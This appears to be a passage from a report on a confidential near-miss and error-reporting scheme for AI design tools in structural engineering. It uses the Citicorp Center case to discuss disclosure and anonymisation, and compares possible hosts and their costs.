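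Members also have to make their own decisions. If ten firms learn that a chatbot leaves out the strength reduction for packing plates, each can stop using it, but the vendor may call it a boycott if they agree to stop buying it. Steptoe's *Key guidelines in light of the new EU Horizontal Guidelines* warns associations against rules that prevent members from taking independent commercial decisions, and against letting members discuss sensitive information even at social events. The reporting form should have no fields for fees or hours saved, and the group should admit any firm that accepts its conditions. An American group that wants more certainty can ask the Department of Justice, through its business review procedure, whether it would challenge the plan.

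### Citicorp Center

One of the best-known near-misses in structural engineering, at Citicorp Center in Manhattan, stayed hidden from most of the profession for 17 years. The 59-storey tower was completed in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, supported the tower on a central core and four tall columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. Steel diagonals inside the walls carry the loads to those columns.

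LeMessurier designed the diagonals with welded joints. The fabricator offered to save $250,000 by using bolts instead, and LeMessurier's firm approved bolts that were strong enough for the forces it had calculated. In the summer of 1978, after a student asked him about the columns, LeMessurier recalculated the effect of wind striking the tower's corners and got much higher forces. He concluded that a joint on the thirtieth floor was likely to fail in the kind of storm that comes about once every 16 years. No check had caught the error, and people were already working in the building.

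Welders fixed steel plates over hundreds of joints. Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, recounts that the bank told the press the building was in no danger, and LeMessurier told a trade magazine the building had more than enough strength. He later defended the "white lies" as a way to avoid terrifying people. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers rejected that defence when it considered a very similar case. Fear of panic can't explain why the silence continued long after the repairs. In April 1995 LeMessurier presented a paper on his forty years of wind engineering to other engineers. It discussed Citicorp at length but left out the crisis, although he had already told the whole story to a journalist. *The New Yorker* published that story less than two months later.

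By then people disagreed about what had happened. LeMessurier said he learned about the bolts only after the tower was complete. A senior colleague told Kremer that the two of them had discussed the change beforehand. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* adds that LeMessurier claimed he never knew who did the calculations for the switch. An independent analyst could have asked everyone involved in 1978, while their memories were fresh.

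Outsiders also couldn't check how great the danger was. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) used wind tunnel data for a building of similar proportions and found that winds on the tower's faces, not its corners, governed the design. The analysis left out neighbouring buildings and the tower's exact shape.

In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh suggests that the original alarm came from how LeMessurier calculated the effect of a corner wind. He appears to have treated it as two full-strength winds hitting adjacent faces at the same time, which doubles the force in some diagonals. But the two peaks seldom coincide, and the American standard that Duthinh cites applies only 75% of each. That rule alone would still give those diagonals 1.5 times the force (0.75 + 0.75), so the better evidence is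 the modern analysis, which follows the wind loads from moment to moment, something the computers of 1978 could not do.

Duthinh worked out LeMessurier's reasoning from a lecture, and finds it surprising because LeMessurier had consulted a leading expert on wind. Duthinh also co-wrote the 2019 paper, so the two studies aren't independent. The danger was probably smaller than LeMessurier believed, and the repairs may have been unnecessary. Lee DeCarolis, who says he was the student who telephoned LeMessurier, accepts that he may have drawn attention to a problem that didn't exist (DeCarolis, in *Citicorp Building*). If LeMessurier had published his analysis in 1978, other engineers could have learned from it, and wind specialists could have tested it once they had the computers to do so.

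### When removing names is not enough

A confidential report would have been hard to anonymise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 8,000 office buildings. Only 40 are over 50 storeys, three of those were finished in the past two years, and one of those three stands on columns at the middle of its sides. Each detail looks harmless, but together they identify the building. Newspapers had also reported the welding, so any engineer in New York could have linked the report to the building.

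The host can still publish part of the lesson. A fabricator replaced welded joints with bolted ones and designed them correctly for the forces the engineers had supplied, but those forces covered only some wind directions. Other designers can learn from this to recheck the loads before they accept a weaker joint, and the account doesn't mention the columns, the height or the city. The host needs the owner's consent to publish the warning about corner winds on a tower with columns in the middle of its sides, because that lesson is about the unusual shape. Without consent, the host can wait for a similar case elsewhere or publish the advice without the story, which will probably persuade fewer people.

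A practical rule is to publish a combination of details only if at least five real projects fit it. Someone who knows that part of the industry should count them. If only three firms in a country design stadium roofs, leaving out the firm's name does little to hide its identity.

Most caught AI errors pass the test easily because they involve common details, such as an 8 m floor beam, which thousands of buildings have. The host can remove the firm, client, location, exact date, file names and drawing title blocks, and keep the tool, version, shortened prompt, wrong answer and right answer. Keeping the tool's name departs from the practice of CROSS, which keeps products confidential, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers.

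### Who should run it

No host is ideal on all counts:

| Host | Trust | Funding | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional body | Fairly high, although it can discipline members | Subscriptions and sometimes public money | Members in firms of every size |
| Insurer | Firms may fear higher premiums | Premiums | Its own policyholders |
| Regulator | Low unless it promises not to punish reporters | Taxes or fees | Everyone it regulates |
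| Vendor | Low, because faults hurt sales | Sales | Users of its own products |
| University | High if vendors don't pay for the work | Grants, which run out | Few firms at first |

A professional body is the best choice to run the scheme if it puts the scheme in a separate unit and keeps the reports away from its disciplinary staff. CROSS already works somewhat like this, with the two engineering institutions and the Health and Safety Executive as sponsors. A university could test the reported faults. Insurers could contribute money or offer discounts to participating firms, as long as the insurers can't read the records.

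In the United States, a non-profit called the Future Society has proposed a national AI incident database that would accept voluntary reports of near-misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements could produce a lot of information that isn't very useful. He also said the proposal would be unlikely to succeed if it exposed companies to lawsuits. Engineers would be unwise to wait for a national database.

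### A staged start

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that the sharing he hoped for between companies and governments has not developed in eight years, and he blames fear of liability for much of the companies' reluctance. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally first and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. In a design office, meeting those requirements mostly means changing templates and checklists.

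A firm that writes 60 full records a year spends 30 hours writing and classifying them, at half an hour each. Sampling 40 calculations each quarter, at 15 minutes per calculation, takes another 40 hours a year. At an assumed £100 an hour, the total is £7,000 a year. After six months the firm should know whether its staff use the log and which faults would interest anyone else.

Ten firms form a closed group and send an independent host the faults that others are likely to meet. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing AI incident schemes collect different information, which makes their records hard to compare, so the firms have to agree on the fields before the first report arrives. They also need the same list of error types, definition of a design check and denominator for error rates. If one firm counts approval by a second chatbot as a check, nobody can compare the errors that get past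 its checks with those at other firms.

If ten firms each send 20 reports a year and an analyst spends four hours on each report, the work takes 800 hours a year, or about half a full-time job. At £100 an hour, that costs £80,000 a year, or £8,000 per firm. This estimate may be a little low, because NASA's railway scheme spends about $750 a report, which would come to $150,000 for 200 reports.

In the earlier example, a firm gained £12,000 a year when all ten shared. After an £8,000 subscription it would gain £4,000, and if two firms left, the remaining eight would gain nothing. A sponsor should therefore pay most of the host's costs for the first year or two, until the firms can judge what the reports are worth to them.

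**Public summaries.** Once the analyst has confirmed a few dozen faults, the host can publish a short warning about each for firms outside the group. If it publishes 40 a year and spends two working days on each, including legal review and the vendor's reply, that adds about £64,000. The total is then £144,000, roughly a fifth of what CROSS costs to run.

CROSS could publish the summaries too, since it already has readers. Its newsletter gained 40% more subscribers in the two years after its 2021 relaunch, although Livesey acknowledges that it still had few for the size of the industry. He expects readership to grow before the number of reports does, because people have to know and trust a scheme before they use it. A sponsor who cancels a new scheme because it received only 30 reports in its first year may be doing so just before the number starts to rise.
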